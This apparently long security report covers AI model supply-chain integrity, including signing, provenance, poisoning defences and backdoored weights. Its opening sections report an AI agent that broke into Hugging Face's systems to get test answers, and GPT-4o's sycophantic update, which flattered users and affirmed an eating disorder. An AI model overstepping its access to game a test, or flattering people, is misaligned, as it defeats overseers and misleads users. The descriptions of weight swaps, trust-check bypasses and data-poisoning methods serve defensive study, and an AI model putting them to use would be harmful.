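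Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dating from 9 July at 02:28 UTC to 13 July at 14:14. Several security systems detected signs of the attack, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), nobody raised the priority of the alerts, and the signs were not connected while the attack was under way. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually connected them. The agent had moved through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

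Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then, 11 days after the first recorded action, that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

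### How Hugging Face could check its models

The agent is confirmed to have read only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with the test it was trying to beat. Whether it changed any models matters more to anyone who downloads them.

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, which records every change as a commit with an author and a time. Weight files are too large for Git, so the repository holds a small pointer file containing the SHA-256 hash of the weights, which are stored separately. If an attacker overwrote the stored weights without changing the pointer, the hashes would no longer match, and Hugging Face could detect this by hashing every stored file again. If there were 2 million models averaging 10 GB each, 100 processor cores that each hashed 1 GB a second would get through all 20 petabytes in a little over two days.

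An attacker could also upload the altered weights as an ordinary commit, and the file would then match its pointer. To find such a commit, Hugging Face would have to list the commits from the days of the intrusion and compare them with its login records. Even then, a commit made with a publisher's stolen token would look legitimate, and often only the publisher could tell that someone else had made it. It therefore makes sense that Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

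Someone who controlled the repository servers might try to rewrite the commit history. Git makes that hard to hide because each commit's identifier is a hash that also covers the previous commit, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. An offline backup, or any copy of the repository made before July, would still have the old identifiers.

A server could still keep the right file in storage and send some users a different one. Hugging Face could look for this by downloading models from outside its network, as a user would, and hashing the files it receives. This check could miss an attack on a few selected users.

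In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face didn't explain which of these checks it had carried out. It described its packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run on a server) as "verified clean", but reported only "no evidence of tampering" for public models, datasets and Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. Verification means that someone compared the files with a trusted reference, and noze confirms that the packages and images matched their expected hashes. The weight of the "no evidence" finding depends on how thoroughly the company had searched by then, three days after the attack ended.

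By 27 July Hugging Face was saying more firmly that, apart from the five datasets, the attack had affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls the company's results "bounded findings" and points out that finding no unauthorised package is different from finding that nobody could have released one. The distinction matters here because, according to noze, the agent obtained write access to the company's software supply chain, though the review found no unauthorised commits there.

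The agent probably changed no models. It seems to have wanted test answers, which it could get by reading, and altering anyone's weights would not have helped. But that conclusion depends partly on the agent's goal. An intruder with similar access who wanted to plant a backdoor would have had several days to try, and few of the site's models came with signed changes that users could check.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

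Some of the best-documented failures involved no intruder. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced anger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

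OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

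OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Above one third, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though no single rating is false.

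This happened without anyone manipulating the votes, unlike in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. Real users had given honest opinions about what they liked, so checks on the origin or format of the ratings would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI had given those opinions too much weight. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

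The ratings may not be the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with one change removed at a time, and its account includes no such comparison.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran it on sets of test questions, including some about behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and released the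 update, a decision it now calls wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI says such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. Flattery would therefore improve a model's results on the test. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but those tests did not show the combined effect of the changes.

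OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This required no retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem lasted roughly five days from the start of the release. This quick recovery depended on having a working earlier version ready to load.

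The support company trains on the same kind of ratings as OpenAI did, but its checks before release are much weaker. OpenAI ran broader tests and a trial with users, and its experienced testers sensed the problem, but it still released the model.

### Correct weights and bad answers at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude models got worse answers than usual, although the model weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

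| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and completed it on all platforms by 18 September | At first 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI processors | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, or obvious errors in code |
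| A compiler error affected how the model picked its next token | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration |

The last fault shows how correct weights can produce wrong text. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one from the likely candidates. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 97% and no other token more than 1%. If the software drops the top candidate by mistake, it has to choose from tokens with probabilities of 1% or less.

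Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could produce different results for which token was most likely, so engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had unintentionally been hiding a separate fault in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. That fault appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

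Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but the company didn't at first connect them with the change.

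The routing fault originally affected 0.8% of requests, which would have made it hard to detect even with a good test. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a fault of that size can lower its score by at most 0.64 percentage points, about half the standard error of a 1,000-question test. A test that bypassed the faulty routing wouldn't have shown any fall. Anthropic has since promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve real users.

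The damage was also uneven. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse month than the averages suggest, while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic also learned only gradually which models were affected. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), it listed Opus 3 as affected by the compiler fault only on 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault began. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, recorded an earlier notice about Opus 4 and 4.1 that gave a duration of 56.5 hours, which fits the postmortem's dates for the stray characters on those two models.

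A hash check would have passed throughout, because the files were correct, but users had no way to confirm this. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and readers have to take its word for that. If someone had replaced the weights with those of a slightly worse model, the first sign might have been the same scattered complaints.

### What an absence of confirmed swaps would prove

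None of these cases is a confirmed swap of the weights behind a running service. HiddenLayer showed a way to make such a swap, ByteDance's case involved training, and the faulty models at OpenAI and Anthropic were the ones those companies had meant to run. The lack of confirmed swaps does not show that they are rare.

A lack of public reports doesn't show that swaps of model weights are rare, because a swap becomes public only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to the file, and publishes the finding. Suppose victims notice 20% of swaps, identify the cause in half of those cases, and publish one in five of the cases they identify. Only 2% of swaps would then become public. The chance of hearing about none would be 82% after ten swaps and 36% after 50. The three assumed rates are guesses, but they would have to be much higher before a lack of reports became reassuring.

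The number of reported weight swaps is probably lower than the number that occur. A company without a protected hash of its weights may never notice a well-made backdoor. At the support company, the next weekly update also overwrites the altered file, destroying the best evidence unless someone saved a copy. A company that does find a swap on its own servers may have strong commercial reasons to keep it quiet, particularly if no law requires disclosure.

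Publicly known incidents are therefore a skewed sample. Anyone could see Tay's failure, and GPT-4o's users could post screenshots. Hugging Face found its intruder partly because the intruder carried out thousands of actions, whereas someone with a stolen password could replace one file and leave. Security companies publish many of the demonstrations, and their research concentrates on weaknesses they know how to find and sell protection against. Counts of incidents by type mostly reflect which ones are easy to see and useful to publish.

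Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share threat information confidentially. This could reveal incidents that companies won't publish, because members could warn one another without telling their customers. It would not reveal swapped weights that the victims hadn't noticed.

A company can learn more from checking its own weights than from news reports. If it checks the weights on its servers against a protected hash on 1,000 separate occasions and never finds a mismatch, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such checks would find one. This assumes the occasions are a fair sample.

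## Hashes, signatures and provenance records for model weights

To check the weights on its servers every week, the support company has to compute a reference hash, protect it and get it to every server. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) does this with a digital signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The format works with any type of model file and with models of any size.

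### From file hashes to a signed manifest

To sign a release, a program hashes every file in it and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The manifest has a fixed order and layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest. The program then signs the manifest and saves it with the signature in a small separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged.

A single signature over the whole manifest is safer than one signature per file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine this week's weights with a faulty template from last month, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, warns of this "integrity drift". The single signature helps only if the publisher lists every file in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, publishers on open model hubs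 rarely do, because they treat templates and configuration files as code that people will keep editing.

Before loading a model, the server checks that the signature is valid and comes from a signer the company accepts. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If any hash differs, it refuses the model. It should also refuse files that the manifest doesn't list, because an attacker can add a file as easily as change one.

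### A valid file, a swapped file and the wrong signer

Suppose the company's servers accept only models that its release job has signed. On Tuesday the attacker replaces the weights in the shared folder. He can leave Monday's signature beside them, or make a new manifest and sign it with his own account.

| What the server finds | Is the signature valid? | Who signed? | Do the hashes match? | Result |
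|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's model | Yes | The release job | Yes | The server loads it |
| Altered weights with Monday's signature | Yes | The release job | No, the weights differ | The server refuses it |
| Altered weights with the attacker's signature | Yes | The attacker | Yes | The server refuses it because of the signer |

The last case is the easiest to get wrong, because a program that checks only whether a model has a valid signature would load the attacker's file. Anyone can sign a file under their own name. The OMS verification command for Sigstore signatures therefore also takes the expected signer's identity and the login service that confirmed it. If the command didn't check the login service, an attacker might get a different service to confirm the same email address. IBM, which signs models in its Granite family, tells users to check for both a particular IBM address and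 IBM's own login service.

The list of accepted signers now needs protection instead of the reference hash. The list is easier to protect because it rarely changes, whereas the hash changes every week.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The company could sign every release with one private key that it keeps for years. This is simple and works without an internet connection. But anyone who copies the key can sign any number of models on their own computer without the company noticing. Once the company discovers the theft, it has to make every server stop trusting the key. It also has to sign its current models again, because the signatures alone don't show which models the thief signed.

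Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to store a private key. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the release job creates a new key pair and proves its identity to a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to that identity. The job signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The log returns proof that it holds the entry, and the job no longer needs its private key.

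The proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. To connect an entry to the top of the tree, a verifier needs one hash per level, or about 30 for a log with a billion entries. A server can therefore check the proof offline. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that anyone can still verify a model after the certificate expires.

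Someone who steals the release job's login can request a new certificate and sign a malicious model. Sigstore doesn't prevent this, but it records it in a log. The design follows a similar log for website certificates, which browser and website operators began to use after attackers broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. The support company signs one model a week, so a second entry in the same week should raise an alarm. If nobody watches the log, the entry will go unnoticed until an investigator looks for it.

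The log also makes it harder for a model hub to send one customer a different version of the weights, because that version would need its own entry under the publisher's name, where the publisher could see it.

A public log reveals who signs and when, which some companies won't want. OMS also supports private Sigstore servers and ordinary keys. HMAC is a simpler method that uses one secret both to approve a file and to check it. *Modelstamp* (2026) offers this as an option and confirmed in a test that anyone with the secret can approve replacement files. Every server in the support company would need a copy of the secret, so an attacker who broke into one server could approve models for all of them.

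### Where to sign and where to verify

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after it is created. If the support company signed the file only when it reached the shared folder, a version altered between training and storage would get a valid signature. The training job should therefore sign the checkpoint, and the test and conversion jobs should verify the signature before using the file.

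NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs its models just before publishing them. A customer who verifies the signature learns that the model hasn't changed since publication, but nothing about the steps inside NVIDIA. CoSAI suggests signing at both points, so that a later investigator can tell whether the file changed in between.

CoSAI recommends that users check a model straight after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. It says this completely removes the risk that a malicious hub alters the model. That is true only if users get the signer's identity or public key from somewhere the hub doesn't control. NVIDIA tells customers to download its public certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer who had already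 saved the certificate and used it to check every later model would notice the change.

Companies that run many servers often use Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes adding the check to the step that downloads the model, before the model server receives it. An operator can choose what happens when a check fails. In "warn" mode, the server starts anyway and the system records a warning. The paper stresses that this mode offers no protection and allows it only for a limited time, while a company moves its existing models to signing.

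The support company could run in warn mode for a few weeks to find its unsigned files, then switch to refusing them. A missing signature would then stop new servers from starting, even if somebody had just forgotten to sign the file. Keeping last week's verified model on each server would let the assistant continue working while staff investigated.

### Why every conversion needs a new signature

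The converted file needs its own signature, just as it needs its own hash. CoSAI says that models produced by retraining, fine-tuning, compression and distillation (training one model to imitate another) also need their own signatures.

At the support company, the conversion job would verify the checkpoint, convert it and sign the result. Its signed statement would also include the checkpoint's hash. A server or an investigator could then trace the running file back to the training job.

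The new signature shows that the conversion job produced the file, not that it converted the weights correctly. To check the conversion, a second machine could repeat it and compare hashes. This is practical when the software always gives the same output for the same input, as it should for a simple format change. Compression to fewer bits may depend on the software version, the settings and the sample text used to adjust it, so all three would need to be identical on both machines. Many people also download compressed versions from someone other than the original publisher, and the publisher's signature doesn't apply to those files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the problem a "verifiability gap" in the supply of compressed models.

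### Old versions with valid signatures

An attacker with access to the shared folder can copy back the model from ten weeks ago with its original signature, without forging anything. The signature is valid because the release job made it, and every hash matches. If the company had withdrawn that model because it had learned the false refund rule, the model would start giving customers that rule again.

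This is a replay attack. *Modelstamp* describes the same weakness in its HMAC option, which shows that someone with the secret approved a file but not that the approval is recent. Sigstore's log doesn't prevent replay either, because an entry for an old model remains genuine after the company releases a newer one.

Each server therefore has to learn which release is current from a source the attacker can't change. The Kubernetes proposal lets an operator specify an exact hash, a rule about accepted signers, or both. Only the exact hash stops a replay. The company would need a protected way to send the new hash every week.

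Servers can rely on a short signed notice that identifies the current release and expires after, say, ten days. To go back a version, an authorised employee signs a new notice. If an attacker stops new notices from arriving, the old one expires and the servers raise an alarm. This is better than a simpler rule that makes servers refuse any version older than the last one they ran, which could block a legitimate recovery such as OpenAI's return to the previous version of GPT-4o after a sycophantic update.

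### Provenance records and a gate that requires them

CoSAI divides the use of signatures into three levels of maturity.

| CoSAI level | What the producer signs | Use for the support company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The files of one model | Detect Tuesday's swap |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links between a model and the models or other parts it came from | Find every later model that descends from a poisoned week |
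| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Detailed records of how the model was made and tested, which automated rules can read | Block a model that has no test result for the exact file |

Level 2 is especially useful to a company that starts each week's training from the previous week's weights. If the company discovered in week 20 that the snapshot from week 14 was poisoned, the links would show at once which models had inherited the problem. Without them, staff would have to reconstruct the history from logs and file dates, which an attacker may have changed.

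A provenance attestation at level 3 contains much more. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what an attestation includes under SLSA, a widely used framework for ordinary software: the identity of the system that built the software, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. For the assistant, the equivalents would be the training job, the training script, the learning rate, and the hashes of Sunday's snapshot, last week's weights and the software libraries.

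An engineer who fills in this record by hand can make mistakes or lie. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits the data and settings to a platform, which trains the model and generates the record itself. Anyone can later upload a file and check its hash against the record. The prototype trains only models that classify or predict from tables and images, so it couldn't train the support assistant, but having the platform write the record instead of the engineer would work for a language model too.

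Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a release gate that uses such records to allow, quarantine or block a model. The gate rejects file formats that can run code when opened, verifies signatures and provenance, and scans for malware. If evidence is missing, it quarantines the model and notifies a person of what is needed. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines the model, and the team may then open it in an isolated environment. If the model unexpectedly tries to connect to the internet, the gate blocks it.

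*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and does not yet include measurements of how much delay the gate causes or how often it blocks harmless models. Such blocks could be frequent at a company that uses many public models, since most of those are unsigned. The support company has an easier task because it produces its own models each week and can require a record from every job.

Its gate could apply four rules:

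- The training record must come from the company's own training job.
- The record must contain the hash of Sunday's snapshot and the hash of an approved model from the week before.
- The test result must name the hash of the file that the company tested.
- That file must be the one the servers will load, or a conversion record must connect the two.

The last two rules fix a gap in the original pipeline, where nobody recorded which file had passed the accuracy test. Testing the converted file directly would be even better, because it would also catch a faulty conversion. Tuesday's altered model would fail these rules, but the model with the false refund rule would pass all four because its records would be complete and accurate.

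### When the signer is compromised

A training job that an attacker has altered can sign a bad model with a genuine identity. The attack on the software company SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020, is a better example of a compromised build than of leaked signing keys, the problem CoSAI uses it to illustrate. The attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company signed the result itself. Short-lived certificates or a log wouldn't have helped, because SolarWinds meant to sign that software.

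An independent machine can often repeat an ordinary software build and compare the hashes, but this is much harder with model training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* points to random steps and hardware-specific optimisations, which can make two runs produce different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch would not be evidence of an attack.

Researchers have also looked for ways to prove that a training run took place. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that some methods require the verifier to see all the training data, which many companies won't allow. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. For large models, these methods are currently too slow or produce proofs that are too large. So trusting a provenance record still means trusting the system that signed it, and the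 company has to restrict who can change that system. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the training script would be a sensible start.

Signing helps to establish responsibility afterwards. CoSAI expects customers to stop trusting a producer who signs false claims. But it goes too far in saying that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence, because a company's signature on a poisoned model is good evidence that the model came from that company.

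### What hashing costs

Hashing accounts for almost all the time it takes to sign and verify model weights. At 0.5 GB a second, hashing the 14 GB assistant takes 28 seconds and hashing a 1.4 TB model takes about 47 minutes.

Meiklejohn and colleagues reduced this by splitting large files into 1 GB pieces, hashing the pieces in parallel and then hashing the list of results. They tested the method on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

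| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.88 seconds | 15.9 GB/s |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.73 seconds | 27.6 GB/s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds | 1.6 GB/s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes | 1.2 GB/s |

The speed falls sharply once a model is larger than the machine's memory. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, so the program could read much of the smaller models from there, but it had to read the larger ones from disk. The first row is therefore too optimistic for the support assistant, even though the size is the same, because a server that has just started must read the weights from disk. At 1.2 GB a second, that would take about 12 seconds, and the 1.4 TB model would take about 20 minutes.

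Signing added roughly half a second for every model, most of it spent contacting the log. Verifying the signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. Saving a 1 TB file took 69 minutes and hashing it took 13, so hashing adds 19% to the time it takes to store a new model of that size.

The server has to read the weights at startup, so hashing each part as it loads adds little time if hashing keeps up with the disk. A separate check beforehand may mean reading the weights twice.

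*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moved the hashing to the GPU and checked the weights as they arrived in its memory. Its fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU in most tests. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 because many CPUs have special instructions for it. With the largest model on an A100 GPU, SHA-256 ran 52 times as fast as on a CPU.

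These figures overstate the advantage of the GPU itself. The CPU program hashed each model from beginning to end, while the GPU program hashed thousands of blocks at once and combined the results in a tree. Meiklejohn and colleagues showed that a CPU with many cores also gains a lot from parallel hashing. Gan and Ghodsi's largest model had 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB, which is smaller than the assistant. That model needed only 54 MB of extra memory, which suggests that memory wouldn't be an obstacle.

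Their system can also sign on the GPU, but this copies the private key into GPU memory. A company worried about attacks on that memory should sign elsewhere. Verification needs only the public key.

### Changes between the check and the load

A program can load something other than what a check approved, as happened with the flaw in Hugging Face's diffusers library. The check was the trust_remote_code setting, which is supposed to stop the library from running code from repositories the user hasn't agreed to trust. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm Zafran found several ways around it.

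One attack was to change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the load. This worked only when a user downloaded the model for the first time, but a popular repository could have enough first-time downloads to make up for the short gap. If 100,000 new users a day downloaded a model, an average of about 0.35 users would be in the gap at any moment. An attacker who switched the file once and quickly switched it back would catch at least one user in about 30% of attempts.

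Another way around the trust check didn't depend on timing. If the user hadn't chosen a custom component, the library turned the empty setting into the file name "None.py" and looked for that file in the repository. The trust check used a different code path and didn't flag the file, so any code in it would run. A verifier that refuses unlisted files would have stopped this if an outsider had added the file to a signed release, but not if a malicious publisher had signed it along with the other files.

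Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May, moving the check to the step that loads the code.

A signature check can fail in the same way. If the support company's server hashes the weights in the shared folder and then reopens the folder to load them, the attacker can swap the file between the two steps. The server should copy the files to a disk that nobody else can write to, then check and load that copy. It could also read each part of the file into memory once, hash it there and use those same bytes.

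Neither method protects weights that an attacker changes in memory later, as in the GPUHammer and Eclypsium attacks. Hardware attestation may help with some of these attacks. The processor runs a program in an isolated area, hashes the software that starts there, and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. The company can then confirm that the server is running the approved software, including the program that checks the weights. The isolation also keeps other software on the machine, even its operating system, out of the isolated area's memory.

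In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Intel researchers plan to combine this with hashing on the GPU. Intel's current technology, TDX, isolates a virtual machine that runs on the CPU. An extension called TDX Connect is meant to include the GPU, where the assistant's weights are. The paper lists hardware attestation among the features that depend on TDX Connect. Gan and Ghodsi note that Nvidia's recent GPUs also have isolation features.

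Attestation at startup wouldn't reveal a bit that flips an hour later. To detect it, the server would have to rehash the weights in GPU memory while running. The hashing speeds Gan and Ghodsi report suggest the overhead could be acceptable, but their design assumes that tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU, and they didn't test it against attacks on memory.

### What a signature leaves unknown

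Google (2025) argues for signing model weights partly because nobody can detect tampering by inspecting them. Critics of signing argue that, because nobody can tell what the weights will do, a signature may only prove who supplied them, not that they are safe.

Das (2026), a security researcher, makes this argument in the summary of a talk planned for November 2026. He says that his team added 136 kilobytes of weights to Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco model for security work, and that a hidden phrase activates them. At 16 bits per weight, this is less than 0.001% of the model. He reported the attack to Cisco.

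Das also says the altered model passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison. It couldn't pass a comparison with Cisco's original files, because adding weights either changes a file's hash or adds a file to the release. It could pass if the attacker supplied the reference hash, or if the hash covered only some of the files. His example therefore supports signing the whole release and checking the signer. It also supports his broader point, because the signature wouldn't help if Cisco itself had released the altered model by mistake.

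He proposes keeping signatures and adding a scan of the weights before release. He says the scan found exactly where his team had inserted a backdoor, though the team already knew what to look for. He also acknowledges that the method fails on some harder tests. This is consistent with mathematical results on undetectable backdoors, which rule out a scan that works for every model.

Behavioural test results apply to the servers only if the servers are running the file that the company tested, and a signature lets the company confirm that. If someone finds the assistant's trigger phrase in December, signatures also help the company find out when the backdoor appeared, because it can try the phrase on every signed release in its archive.

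Some tests try to identify unsigned models. Cisco's *models dont have passports* compares weights and behaviour to determine whether one model descends from another. It uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models as a test case because public documents show that some of them began with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The comparison could help a company that has downloaded an unsigned model with a doubtful history. It wouldn't distinguish a clean copy of Qwen from ProjectDiscovery's backdoored copy, since both descend from Qwen.

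### Who signs models today

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS software in April 2025. NVIDIA says it has signed every model of its own in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. It doesn't say how many, and the claim doesn't cover models that other companies publish there. HiddenLayer, which helped to develop the OMS format, says that Google's model hub, Kaggle, is adopting it too. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing tools.

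The only measured signing rate is for Hugging Face, where under 2% of changes were signed, according to two studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. To sign changes this way, a publisher has to create and manage a key. Both studies predate the first stable version of OMS, so they don't show how many publishers use the new format.

The history of ordinary software suggests that an optional feature of this kind won't spread by itself. The Python Package Index, which distributes Python software, let publishers upload signatures for years. Few did, and users couldn't verify a significant share of the signatures, so the index dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, a similar service for Java, requires a signature for every package.

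Sigstore's developers hope to avoid the Python index's experience by making signing automatic. A training program would sign the model whenever it saved one, and a hub could sign any unsigned model at upload. Signing at upload would quickly raise the number of signed models, but each signature would show only what the hub had received. An attacker with a stolen access token could upload altered weights, and the hub would sign them.

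The number of signed models also doesn't show how many people check the signatures. NGC puts a "Signed" badge on a model's page, which a customer could easily mistake for verification, but verifying the model requires downloading the signature and running a separate program. NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions leave that step to the user, who may skip it. Most of the popular download scripts for the two face-photo collections similarly skipped checking the hashes. Software that verifies every model by default and refuses to load any that fail would protect far more people than adding badges would.

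## Checks on training data and on the retrained model before release

A server that verifies every signature will still load a model that has learned the false refund rule. To prevent this, the support company has to check the conversations before training on them and the new weights before deploying them. Suppose it adds these checks to its next weekly update.

### Who sent the data, and how much each person can send

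On Sunday the snapshot job collects 10,000 rated conversations from a database that several people and scripts can write to. When a customer rates a conversation, the assistant's servers can sign a record containing the conversation, the account number, the time and the hash of the model that wrote the answer. The job then drops every row without a valid signature. This excludes conversations that a contractor invented and typed into the database. It doesn't exclude dishonest ratings from customers, because their conversations are real.

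The job then hashes the snapshot, and every later step checks the hash before reading the data, to catch any edits made after validation. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, more than one person's approval for any change to a dataset, and a log of every filter and edit. The company needs the log to tell tampering from legitimate cleaning, which also changes the hash. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many such measures reduce productivity enough to deter companies.

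Customers' deletion requests complicate hash checks. If the company hashes the snapshot of 10,000 conversations as a single file, deleting one conversation changes the hash, so the original hash can no longer verify the rest. If it hashes each conversation separately and signs the list of hashes, it can still verify the other 9,999.

The company can also limit how much any one account contributes. In the refund example, the attackers needed 196 of the week's conversations to match the honest customers. If the company uses at most two ratings per account each week, the attackers need 98 accounts. A backdoor with a rare trigger takes fewer accounts to plant, since someone who submits ten poisoned examples a week needs only five. With a second limit of ten ratings per account per year, that person would need 25 accounts to submit 250 examples in a year. The protection depends on what an account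 costs, so it makes sense to count ratings only from customers who have paid for something.

Training separate models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote also limits the influence of poisoned samples, but it can fail when there are few parts. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested this and other defences on malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels. With no defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average in one of the two main settings, and most combinations of detector and defence left the success rate close to the undefended rate. The voting defence used only five parts, so three corrupted models could win the vote. Ten poisoned samples scattered at random over five parts will reach at least three of them more than 99% of the time, though one sample may not be enough to corrupt a model.

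### Format and distribution checks

Data validation usually starts with a schema, a description of what each row should contain. The assistant's schema might require a rating of "up" or "down", a known language code and a non-empty answer. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) described the system Google built for such checks in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. They argue that errors in the data can cancel out any gain from better training methods, so data deserves as much care as the algorithms.

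Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, cite the Google work as showing that, in production, bugs in code often cause bad data and comparing new data with a rolling sample of old data raises too many false alarms. They call schema validation "necessary but not sufficient". In their case study at Meta, the pipelines already checked data against schemas but still had many corrupted datasets.

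The faulty update that records thumbs down as thumbs up would pass the schema check, because "up" is a permitted value. To catch it, the company has to compare the new data with data from earlier weeks.

A simple check compares each category's share of the data last week, pᵢ, with its share this week, qᵢ, and finds the largest gap, max |pᵢ − qᵢ|. If conversations from the mobile app rise from 12% to 19% of the total and no other source's share changes by more, the gap is 0.07. A threshold of 0.05 would block the update until somebody finds out why the mobile app's share rose.

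Whether the check catches an error can depend on which categories it compares. Suppose 3% of conversations are in Portuguese, and customers normally give 70% of those a thumbs up. After the faulty update, 100% get one. The share of thumbs up rises by only 0.9 percentage points across the whole dataset, which passes the check, but by 30 points among Portuguese conversations, which fails it.

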